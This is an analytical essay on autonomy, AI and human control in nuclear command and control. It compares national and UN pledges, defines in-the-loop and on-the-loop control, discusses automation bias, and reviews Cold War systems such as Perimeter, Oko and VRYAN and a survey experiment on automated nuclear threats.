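States could also write a separate ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which would avoid the convention's limit to conventional weapons. It makes sense for the ban to include dual-capable platforms because an enemy often cannot tell whether a submarine or aircraft is carrying nuclear or conventional weapons. Including them would also stop a state from building an autonomous vehicle for conventional use and adding nuclear warheads later. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, is an obvious candidate for such a ban.

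The drawback is that the ban could affect many conventional weapons. If "dual-capable" meant any vehicle that could physically carry a nuclear warhead, the ban might cover large uncrewed aircraft that their owners never planned to arm with one. If it meant only vehicles that a state had certified for nuclear use, the state could avoid the ban by delaying certification until a crisis.

Such a ban would also need to define "autonomous". SIPRI's short definition of autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without human input, would cover every ballistic missile, since they all steer themselves. A definition based on "select and engage" might miss the launch program. Drafters could avoid both problems by naming the functions that no machine may perform, such as choosing a nuclear weapon's targets or starting its launch. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes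 of AI systems they find destabilising. That could give the drafters a starting point.

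## What human control means and what states have promised

A program that fires missiles whenever an alarm sounds may fall outside the definitions of autonomous weapons, but it would seem to break a promise that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At least seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed a statement of this kind. The statements differ in what they require a person to do and in which parts of NC3 they cover. Su and colleagues find little clarity about what states mean by "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop", "human control" and "meaningful human control".

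### What each term requires at the moment of decision

Suppose a computer detects an apparent attack, proposes a response, and gives an officer 60 seconds to consider it. If the officer is **in the loop**, the computer carries out the response only if they approve it. If the officer is **on the loop**, the computer carries out the response after 60 seconds unless they stop it. If the officer is **out of the loop**, they can neither approve the response nor stop it.

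The two arrangements give different results when the officer does nothing, perhaps because the connection has failed or they have not decided. The detector in the earlier false-alarm calculation produced 53 false alarms a century and caught 99 per cent of attacks, with one attack expected per century. Suppose the officer fails to respond in time in 5 per cent of cases and makes the right choice in the rest. With the officer on the loop, the computer would act on 5 per cent of the false alarms, or two to three a century. With the officer in the loop, it would act on none of them, but would fail to respond to a detected attack about once in 2,000 years.

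Navies accept on-the-loop guns because a ship may sink if firing has to wait for approval. A nuclear launch that went ahead because an officer stayed silent would be far worse than a wasted burst of gunfire. But a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may dislike in-the-loop control, since an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing everyone with the authority to approve it.

Unlike the previous two terms, **meaningful human control** is an attempt to set a standard for the officer's thinking. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments have never agreed on a definition. Its supporters usually mean that a person understands the weapon and the situation, has time to think, and can change the outcome. According to Su and colleagues, the weapons talks have emphasised accountability, judgement and the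 capacity to intervene, but states interpret these ideas very differently.

An officer who saw only the words "attack, 99%" and had 60 seconds to press a button would be in the loop, but few people would call that meaningful control. It is harder to say how much time and information would be enough. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person could hardly investigate anything in that time before approving it.

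The United States prefers another phrase for conventional weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. They also distinguish judgment from manual control. A commander might study a stretch of sea, conclude that only enemy warships are in it, and launch a missile that selects one of them. The commander has exercised judgment, although no one acts when the missile selects its target.

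| Term | What a person must do at the moment of decision | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve the action | The system does not act |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and stop the action if it is wrong | The system acts |
| Meaningful human control | Understand the situation and be able to change the outcome, to a degree that states have not agreed | Depends on the design |
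| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Possibly nothing, if a commander exercised judgment earlier | Depends on the design |

Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the United States applies "human control" to nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" to conventional weapons, which could complicate rules for platforms that serve both purposes. If an uncrewed aircraft could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, its designers would have to meet the nuclear standard from the start or change the software each time the aircraft switched from one type to the other.

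### Why Horowitz objects to "in the loop"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, although many people believe that American policy does. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2019 study *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, led the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision. Su and colleagues cite his May 2025 article *Autonomous weapon systems: No human-in-the-loop required, and other myths dispelled*, whose title also suggests that there is no such requirement.

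Horowitz objects that the phrase wrongly suggests that a person supervises a weapon until it hits its target. Armed forces have for decades used missiles that nobody supervises after launch. For example, a pilot may fire a radar-guided missile at an aircraft too far away to see. In the last part of its flight, when the pilot may already have turned back, the missile switches on its own radar and steers towards whatever the radar finds.

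If "in the loop" meant that a person must approve each step of an attack, it would rule out this missile, which most governments regard as an ordinary weapon. Requiring approval only for the launch would permit the missile, but also a drone that searched for targets by itself for ten hours after an operator launched it.

His objection has less force for the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone makes that decision, so it is easy to say what being in the loop means there. It is harder to say at earlier stages, where a satellite reports a flash of heat without anyone's approval. A pledge to keep a person in the loop therefore means little unless it specifies which action the person must approve.

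### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Su and colleagues warn that operators may come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own independent judgement. Mennesson and Harjani add that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a colleague's, so people may rely on them too much under pressure.

An officer who approves whatever the computer recommends is still in the loop. Suppose the computer makes ten wrong recommendations in every 10,000 cases. An officer who checks the evidence independently and catches 90 per cent of the errors lets one through. An officer who usually trusts the computer and catches only 10 per cent lets nine through, only one fewer than if there were no officer.

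Their superiors might not notice the difference. The chance that the computer makes no mistakes in 200 recommendations is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. If the careful officer also approved every correct recommendation, the two would probably have identical records, with 200 approvals and no errors. A more reliable computer would make this problem worse, since officers would get less practice in disagreeing and their superiors would have fewer chances to find out who was checking. Superiors could test officers by inserting errors into exercises, although officers may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary night.

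An officer who is willing to check a recommendation also needs independent information to check it against. If the radar picture, the missile count and the recommendation all come from the same software, even a conscientious officer may be unable to find an error. A leader has a similar problem with strike options. Suppose planning software evaluates 50 possible responses and displays three. The leader can choose freely among those three, but the software has already excluded the other 47, which might have included waiting.

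Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that faster operations may endanger human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". The statement suggests that trained systems increasingly shape what American nuclear commanders know. It does not show that AI is assessing attacks, since Strategic Command also has other work.

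### The nuclear pledges compared

The United States made the most detailed national promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. According to Saalman, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to "initiate" or "terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

In this promise, "informing" covers the warning of an attack, the assessment of that warning and the advice a president receives. "Executing" covers the launch order and the crews who carry it out. The word "terminate" adds decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which few other pledges mention. The wording clearly implies, but does not state, that a person must make the decision itself.

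The weakest word is "critical", because the government that makes the promise also decides what is critical. American practice calls for confirmation by two types of sensor. An official could argue that no single satellite is critical, because a radar would reveal its error, and then make the same argument about the radar. But if the alarm as a whole is critical, the promise is difficult to reconcile with existing equipment, which sends alerts without requiring human approval. The US government presumably means that people must assess the alert before anyone acts on it, which is sensible but falls short of a human in the loop for "all actions".

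France, the United Kingdom and the United States used similar language in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Control and involvement" is vaguer than "in the loop" because it does not require the system to wait for approval. A person who could interrupt the system might be enough. The three states probably included the word "sovereign" to make clear that each government would still decide for itself.

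The same idea appears in the Blueprint for Action from REAIM, a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. Su and colleagues report that France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the governments that endorsed it, but China and India did not.

China's most specific statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording does not cover informing that decision or carrying it out. An AI system could detect an attack, judge it genuine and recommend a response, as long as a person decided whether to accept the recommendation.

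The words "human control over the decision" also do not specify when the person has to decide. A government could say that the leader who switched on the launch program had decided in advance to launch if an alarm sounded. Most people would consider this an evasion, but the wording does not exclude it. The American posture review is harder to evade in this way because it also requires a person in the loop when the order is carried out.

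The US Congress put a similar requirement into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. It declared that, as a matter of US policy, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person actively does, so failing to press a stop button would not qualify. The passage also mentions the working of the weapons and the validation of messages from command authorities, but not warning, assessment or advice. It is a statement of policy with no penalty, though an administration would find it harder to abandon than a sentence in a review.

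The status of the 2022 posture review is less certain. Saalman notes that the Trump administration issued no official posture review in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* reports that the Pentagon chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead. The 2022 promise may therefore remain in force simply because no later review has replaced it.

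China's language has become more general since 2024. China called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, and Saalman finds that its arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to that phrase without naming nuclear weapons. The phrase could cover more than the 2024 Biden–Xi affirmation, because it concerns whole systems, or less, because China has not said which systems are relevant. The white paper did not withdraw that affirmation.

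Russia's report to the 2026 NPT review conference said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to a machine translation quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The "field of nuclear weapons" could include every stage of NC3, but people can play a decisive role in the field overall while machines run parts of it alone. India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India's statement acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but its principle covers only the decision to use the weapons.

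The table compares the stages each commitment covers. It includes General Assembly resolution 80/23, which is a demand by other states rather than a pledge by the nuclear powers.

| Commitment | Warning and assessment | Options and advice | Decision | Sending and carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Where "critical" | Where "critical" | Assumed | Where "critical" |
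| France, United Kingdom and United States, 2022 | Where "critical" | Where "critical" | Assumed | Where "critical" |
| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Not clearly |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| India's statement, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Not clearly |
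| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-submitted the draft. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, a few weeks before the full Assembly adopted it.

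Paragraph 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems include AI. Paragraph 2, which covers only systems that integrate AI, "urges" nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will remain under such control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly defined none of these terms. Mennesson and Harjani list the meanings of human control and oversight among the questions that governments still have to settle.

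Paragraph 1 is broader than any of the national pledges, but less precise as a result. It requires control over *systems*, whereas the Biden–Xi affirmation requires control over a *decision*. A general who could switch off a launch program at any time would arguably control and oversee it, even if the program could fire without the general's approval. The paragraph's scope also depends on what NC3 includes, which China and the United States may not agree on.

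Paragraph 2 would address the launch program more directly, but only if the program counts as AI. A government that reserved the term "AI" for trained systems could say that a program with written rules did not qualify. It could also argue that the program does not act "autonomously" under the Defense Science Board's definition, which excludes machines that merely follow fixed rules. The phrase "initiate decisions", on the other hand, could cover too much. An automatic alarm that summons officers to a threat conference arguably initiates a decision, although the sponsors were surely thinking of launches.

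States could also dispute which countries paragraph 2 addresses. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon State" means one of five countries: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could therefore say that the Assembly was not addressing them. The states it did address should report on their policies voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could publish a single sentence and keep the rest secret.

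According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states voted against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

China abstained for much the same reason that led France, the United Kingdom and the United States to vote against: the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3. The text did omit them, since the Assembly mentioned opportunities for AI only in disarmament, such as improving verification, and not its possible use in improving early warning. But this omission does not explain why the three Western governments opposed a demand so close to their own 2022 promise. They more likely did so because the demand applies to all of NC3, without the limiting word "critical", and because it came from other states.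 Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

The Assembly acknowledged the earlier promises in its preamble, but attributed the words about "informing and executing" only to France and the United Kingdom. It credited the United States with the narrower affirmation Biden had made with Xi. The preamble does not explain the difference.

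Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. They had an opportunity a few months later at the 2026 NPT review conference, which all five attend as treaty members. The conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

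Pakistan also objected that the resolution missed risks from AI outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and what they disclose about them. Its first point is a good one. Su and colleagues report that the BrahMos missiles India fired in May 2025 used AI-based guidance and target recognition. The missiles were conventional weapons, so human control over India's nuclear command system would not have given Pakistan more time to identify them.

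The United States also complained, more sharply, about a "global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare reports that it was explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general, so the complaint is not evidence of why it opposed 80/23.

In paragraph 4, the Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026, but did not commit to adopting another text. India, which had abstained on the resolution in 2025, made its statement of 19 October during that session's disarmament debate. It endorsed less than the resolution demanded and did not accept human control over the whole of NC3.

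The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further in their declaration of 4 December 2026, which named early-warning systems as well as NC3 and called on nuclear states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The states willing to accept the broadest wording therefore have no nuclear command systems to which it could apply.

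### Objections to promises of human control

Critics say that keeping a person in the loop offers little more than an illusion of safety. *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe for nuclear weapons* (Peter Rautenbach, 2023) and *Beyond human-in-the-loop* (Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, 2024), both cited by Su and colleagues, make a similar point in their titles. The objection is strongest against pledges that cover only the decision. A leader with six minutes, one source of information and a computer's recommendation would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording by approving the recommendation. The promise could even do harm if governments took it to mean that they could safely automate everything before the decision.

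Even so, the narrow promise has some value. States that kept it could not let a computer launch nuclear weapons without a person deciding at the time, unless they argued that a person had decided in advance. A person can also use knowledge the software lacks, such as that an exercise is under way. Automation bias makes people less likely to catch errors, but a person who catches one false warning in ten still prevents some disasters that an automatic system would not.

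The better reply is to improve the promises. A state could promise to give its officers evidence that does not come from the software they are checking, and to train them to reject bad recommendations. It could also promise not to punish an officer who delays a response to check. None of this would help much if a missile were less than a minute away. In that case, the only real remedy is a nuclear strategy that does not require an immediate response, for example because enough of the country's forces could survive the attack and retaliate later.

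Some opponents of nuclear weapons have a different worry, that a promise to keep nuclear decisions in human hands could legitimise those decisions by implying that a nuclear attack is acceptable if a person orders it. This objection reportedly affected the US-led Political Declaration on military AI. The version that Washington published in February 2023 included a sentence, much like one in the 2022 joint paper, on keeping human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The November version omitted it because some governments were unwilling to endorse language that seemed to accept nuclear use. The removal made the declaration easier for them to sign but left it without any specific commitment on nuclear weapons.

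The wording of the original sentence gave these critics some grounds for concern, because the phrase "sovereign decisions" implies that a state is entitled to decide on nuclear use. But drafters can promise human control without suggesting this. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly attached the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to its main demands, and affirmed that measures to reduce nuclear risk are "not a substitute" for disarmament. The six states that submitted the draft all belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so they evidently did not think that asking for human control over these weapons meant approving of their use.

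### The September 2026 proposals for a shared definition

In September 2026, the American researcher Melanie Sisson and the Chinese researcher Tianjiao Jiang published proposals for their governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson works at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Jiang at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

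Jiang proposed that the United States and China agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, they could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, he argued, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Biden–Xi affirmation already allows this. One country could take it to mean that a person must approve each launch, and the other that a person must be able to stop one, and both could truthfully say that they accepted human control.

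He also wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson similarly argued that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

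These proposals would extend human control to non-nuclear weapons. The national pledges cover only a state's control over its own nuclear weapons, so they do not prevent its software from disabling another country's warning satellites. A country that suddenly lost those satellites might fear that a nuclear attack was coming, even if people still controlled every nuclear weapon on both sides.

Jiang also suggested a military hotline for AI incidents, which would let one government tell the other that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and other experts question whether the existing crisis line is useful. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman doubts that anyone in Beijing would speak before the leadership had agreed on a response, which could take days.

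Neither the United States nor China has publicly endorsed the proposals. Both are wary of measures that might slow their own technology, and even without that concern, the definition of human control would be difficult to negotiate. The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" for conventional weapons and prefers the term "judgment", while China has not explained what it means by human control over nuclear weapons.

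## The definitions applied to nuclear systems since the Cold War

The Soviet Union built a retaliatory system similar to the imaginary launch program in the earlier examples, and warning computers in both superpowers raised false alarms of nuclear attack. How these systems should be classified often depends more on what the people around them had to do than on the software.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

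On 9 November 1979, computers at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Senior officers convened a threat-assessment conference, the land-based missile force received a preliminary warning, and the interceptor aircraft defending North America went on alert. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the officers then reviewed the raw data from satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert.

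NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In its 1981 report, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also attributed the alarm to test data.

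The sensors had therefore worked correctly. The false warning spread because, as the memorandum to the president *False Alarm* explains, the system "automatically transmits such warnings" to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Since no person had to approve the transmission, it was autonomous under SIPRI's short definition, but only automated under the Defense Science Board's. People still had to decide whether the warning was real.

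On 3 June 1980, the screens showed another Soviet attack, but this time the number of missiles kept changing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the president's airborne command post moved into position for take-off but stayed on the ground. Commanders stood their forces down because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that almost identical data appeared three days later and some bomber crews started their engines. Testimony published by GAO in 1985 attributed the false alarms to a faulty 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. Fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facilities cost more than $16 million.

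The 1979 American false alarm occurred because the network distributed test data, and the 1980 alarm occurred because a hardware fault corrupted the network's messages. Detection software did not mistake something harmless for a missile in either case, so replacing it with a trained model would not have prevented the alarms. A rule about AI in attack detection would not have applied to the parts that failed.

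The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was a detection error. Shortly after midnight, the satellite warning system Oko reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, and his team checked other intelligence but could not establish whether the warning was false. Petrov knew the system's limitations and thought such a small attack made no sense. He later said, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

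Accounts differ on what he did next. In *Delegating Destruction*, a paper on automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that he decided not to report the warning to his superiors. Boulanin and colleagues and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) both say he reported it to them as a false alarm. If he did, they could have questioned his judgement, but if he reported nothing, his decision alone kept the computer's warning from leading to a possible launch order.

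Oko also shows a weakness in defining AI by task. SIPRI's definition covers problems that only human cognition could previously solve. Oko could qualify because picking out a missile in a satellite image resembles the work of a photo analyst. But no person had ever watched for launches from orbit, so a government could argue that Oko falls outside the definition because its job was new.

### Perimeter and the crew in the bunker

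Perimeter, the retaliatory system that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985, remained secret until the end of the Cold War. Western writers usually call it Dead Hand. Boulanin and colleagues, who rely on David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, describe it as a rule with three conditions:

- someone had switched the system on;
- a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil;
- the system had lost its link to the General Staff's war room.

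Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. If all three of its conditions were true, the system treated the leaders as dead and began the process of retaliation. This logic was simple. Three true-or-false conditions have eight possible combinations, and only one would trigger retaliation.

The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* notes that the extent of automation in the Soviet Perimeter system is still in dispute. Blair (2014), a specialist in nuclear command and former American launch officer, writes that the Soviets built an apparatus that "automated retaliation". But Hoffman writes that Perimeter passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep, protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise describes a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch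 button, and adds that the system was less automatic than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

Under SIPRI's short definition, if the crew had to decide whether to launch, Perimeter would be autonomous in detecting an attack and transferring launch authority to the crew, but not in launching. If no crew had to decide, it would be autonomous in all three functions. Under the Defense Science Board's definition, both versions are automated because they apply three fixed conditions, regardless of whether a person acts on the result.

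The version with a crew has more detailed support, and it explains why several authors choose an intermediate term. Boulanin and colleagues call Perimeter "semi-automated", while *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it "semi-autonomous". But this version is difficult to reconcile with another of Blair's findings, that Soviet leaders rejected giving commanders advance authority to launch, whereas American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority. Handing the decision to a bunker crew would seem to do what Soviet leaders disliked. They may have accepted it because the crew would receive this power only after losing contact with them, and because they could leave the system switched off in peacetime.

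The crew could refuse to launch, which is important, but they would know little about the situation above ground, so their presence does not settle how much control people had. The conditions they relied on were also not independent, since a single nuclear explosion could both set off the sensors and cut the link to Moscow while the leaders were still alive. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would want to know how many weapons had exploded and where, but the published accounts do not establish whether the crew would have had this information.

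Perimeter could fire a rocket that broadcast the launch order to the missile forces. The United States had a similar rocket for sending recorded orders when other communications failed, but it did not build an equivalent of Perimeter because it feared that a malfunction could cause a nuclear catastrophe. Perimeter was a "dead hand" because of what had to happen before anyone could fire its rocket, not because of the rocket itself.

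Russia has reportedly upgraded Perimeter, but Boulanin and colleagues could not determine whether the upgrades involved AI. Classifying the current version would first require knowing whether the crew still has to act.

### What is known about Poseidon

Poseidon is an uncrewed Russian underwater vehicle. Boulanin and colleagues describe it as nuclear-powered and able to carry a nuclear weapon, and cite a February 2019 report by the Russian news agency TASS in which Vladimir Putin said a key stage of its trials was complete. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing. The programme's existence is therefore well documented, but much of the evidence about its progress comes from Russian officials, who have an interest in making the weapon sound impressive.

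Poseidon's autonomy is mostly inferred. Boulanin and colleagues refer readers to a 2019 chapter on "nuclear-powered autonomous weapons", and many people call Poseidon autonomous too. It very likely navigates with some autonomy, because radio waves travel poorly through seawater and nobody could continuously steer a deep-running vehicle across an ocean. But this would make Poseidon autonomous only in the sense that a cruise missile is. The claim that it could choose its own target, or decide by itself to attack after losing contact with Moscow, is far more serious and would need separate evidence.

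Poseidon may pose a problem for human control even if people choose the target and order the launch. Suppose it had to travel 8,000 km at 100 km/h, a speed chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The journey would take 80 hours, compared with about half an hour for an intercontinental missile. Russia and the target country might agree to a ceasefire on the second day. If Russia could not contact the vehicle, no one could reverse the decision to attack, even though people had made it. Whether Poseidon can receive a recall order therefore matters more than whether its navigation software counts as AI.

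### Machines that advise

A language model that advised a commander would use far more sophisticated software than Perimeter but would have no power to launch anything. A model asked to summarise reports of a possible attack and propose three responses is AI under any definition, and it automates the work of a staff officer. It may also be autonomous under the Defense Science Board's definition, but under SIPRI's it is autonomous only in drafting the advice.

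Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and giving decision-makers more information than they can handle in a crisis. These dangers exist even if the machine has no authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an opponent might manipulate a model's inputs. Because nobody has data on fighting a nuclear war, a model's fluency on the subject is not evidence that its advice would work.

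The Soviet Union had a much earlier advisory system, a computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe it in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper. Soviet officials gave VRYAN selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears. The resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. People remained in charge throughout, so a pledge that only humans would decide on nuclear use would have permitted VRYAN.

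### The classifications compared

The table applies the definitions to each system. Perimeter appears twice because the accounts of it differ. "SIPRI" refers to the short definition of autonomy, and "DSB" to the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition.

| System | AI in the broad sense? | AI if it must be trained on data? | Automated? | Autonomous? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warning network, 1979 and 1980 | Open to argument | No | Yes: displaying and sending warnings | SIPRI: yes, for those tasks. DSB: no | Officers checked the sensor data and cancelled the alerts |
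| Oko, 1983 | Probably | Presumably not | Yes: detection | SIPRI: yes, for detection. DSB: no | Petrov judged the warning false |
| VRYAN, 1980s | Probably | Unclear | Yes: estimating risk | SIPRI: only in calculating. DSB: unclear | Officials chose the data and used the results |
| Perimeter, if a crew decided | Open to argument | No | Yes: detection and transfer of authority | SIPRI: yes, except for launching. DSB: no | Leaders switched it on; the crew decided |
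| Perimeter, if no crew decided | Open to argument | No | Yes: including launch | SIPRI: yes. DSB: no | Leaders switched it on |
| Poseidon | Probably | Unknown | Yes: navigation | SIPRI: probably, for navigation. DSB: unknown | Unknown after launch |
| Language model advising a commander | Yes | Yes | Yes: drafting advice | SIPRI: only in drafting. DSB: probably | The commander decides |

The two versions of Perimeter differ in whether a machine could start a nuclear war, yet they get the same answers in both AI columns and under the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy. A treaty that relied on any of these three tests would treat them alike. SIPRI's definition separates them only when applied to each function separately, because both versions performed at least one function without human input.

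Only the language model has a clear "yes" in the third column, so a ban on trained AI would probably have affected none of the Cold War systems. The broad definition might cover them all, but only if tasks as simple as Perimeter's count as needing intelligence. Perimeter treated the loss of a communications link as a sign that the leaders were dead, and a simple electrical circuit could have done the same.

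### Has nuclear command had automation but not autonomy?

Writers often say that nuclear command has long had "automation but not autonomy". The fullest case for this view in the AI debate is in the historical part of SIPRI's 2020 study. Boulanin and colleagues describe how the superpowers began to automate early warning, logistical planning and missile guidance in the 1960s. Policymakers were reluctant to give machines "higher-order assessments" or launch decisions because the sensors and computers were too crude. Their history draws on John Borrie's chapter about Cold War automation in the 2019 volume that Boulanin edited, and on older books by Bruce Blair (1993) and the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich (2003).

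The history shows that people normally kept the decision to launch, which is a narrower claim than the slogan. It does not show that the machines lacked autonomy. The same SIPRI study says that autonomous systems "have been around for a long time", and its definition would cover a missile that guides itself or a network that distributes warnings without approval. The slogan is true mainly under the Defense Science Board's stricter definition.

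The study also mentions two exceptions to human decision-making: retaliation after the leadership's death, for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter, and missile defence. Missile defence systems generally had a "pre-authorized" mode for attacks that left people no time to respond. Both superpowers built missile defences with nuclear-armed interceptors during the Cold War. If those interceptors could fire in this mode, a machine could have used a nuclear weapon against an incoming warhead without anyone approving the shot.

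A more accurate description would be that nuclear forces have long had autonomous functions, while people have nearly always kept control of the decision to attack another country. This wording is less memorable, but a government could not use it to imply that a person still had to approve a launch by a fully automatic retaliatory system.

### An experiment with automated threats

The word "automated" could also affect how an enemy responds to a threat. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, tested this with surveys in the United Kingdom. They reason from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe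 because carrying it out could be suicidal. Self-preservation does not affect a computer's decisions unless someone programs it to, so a leader who gives a computer the launch decision may seem more likely to carry out the threat.

All participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the UK or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, "Russia's artificial intelligence systems would automatically launch a nuclear weapon" if they detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". Participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

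The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they randomly assigned 800 members of the public to one version or the other. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people but removed the sentences about who made the final decision, since a real system might let people override it. In October 2024 they used the revised wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because this group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

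| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for crossing the red line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
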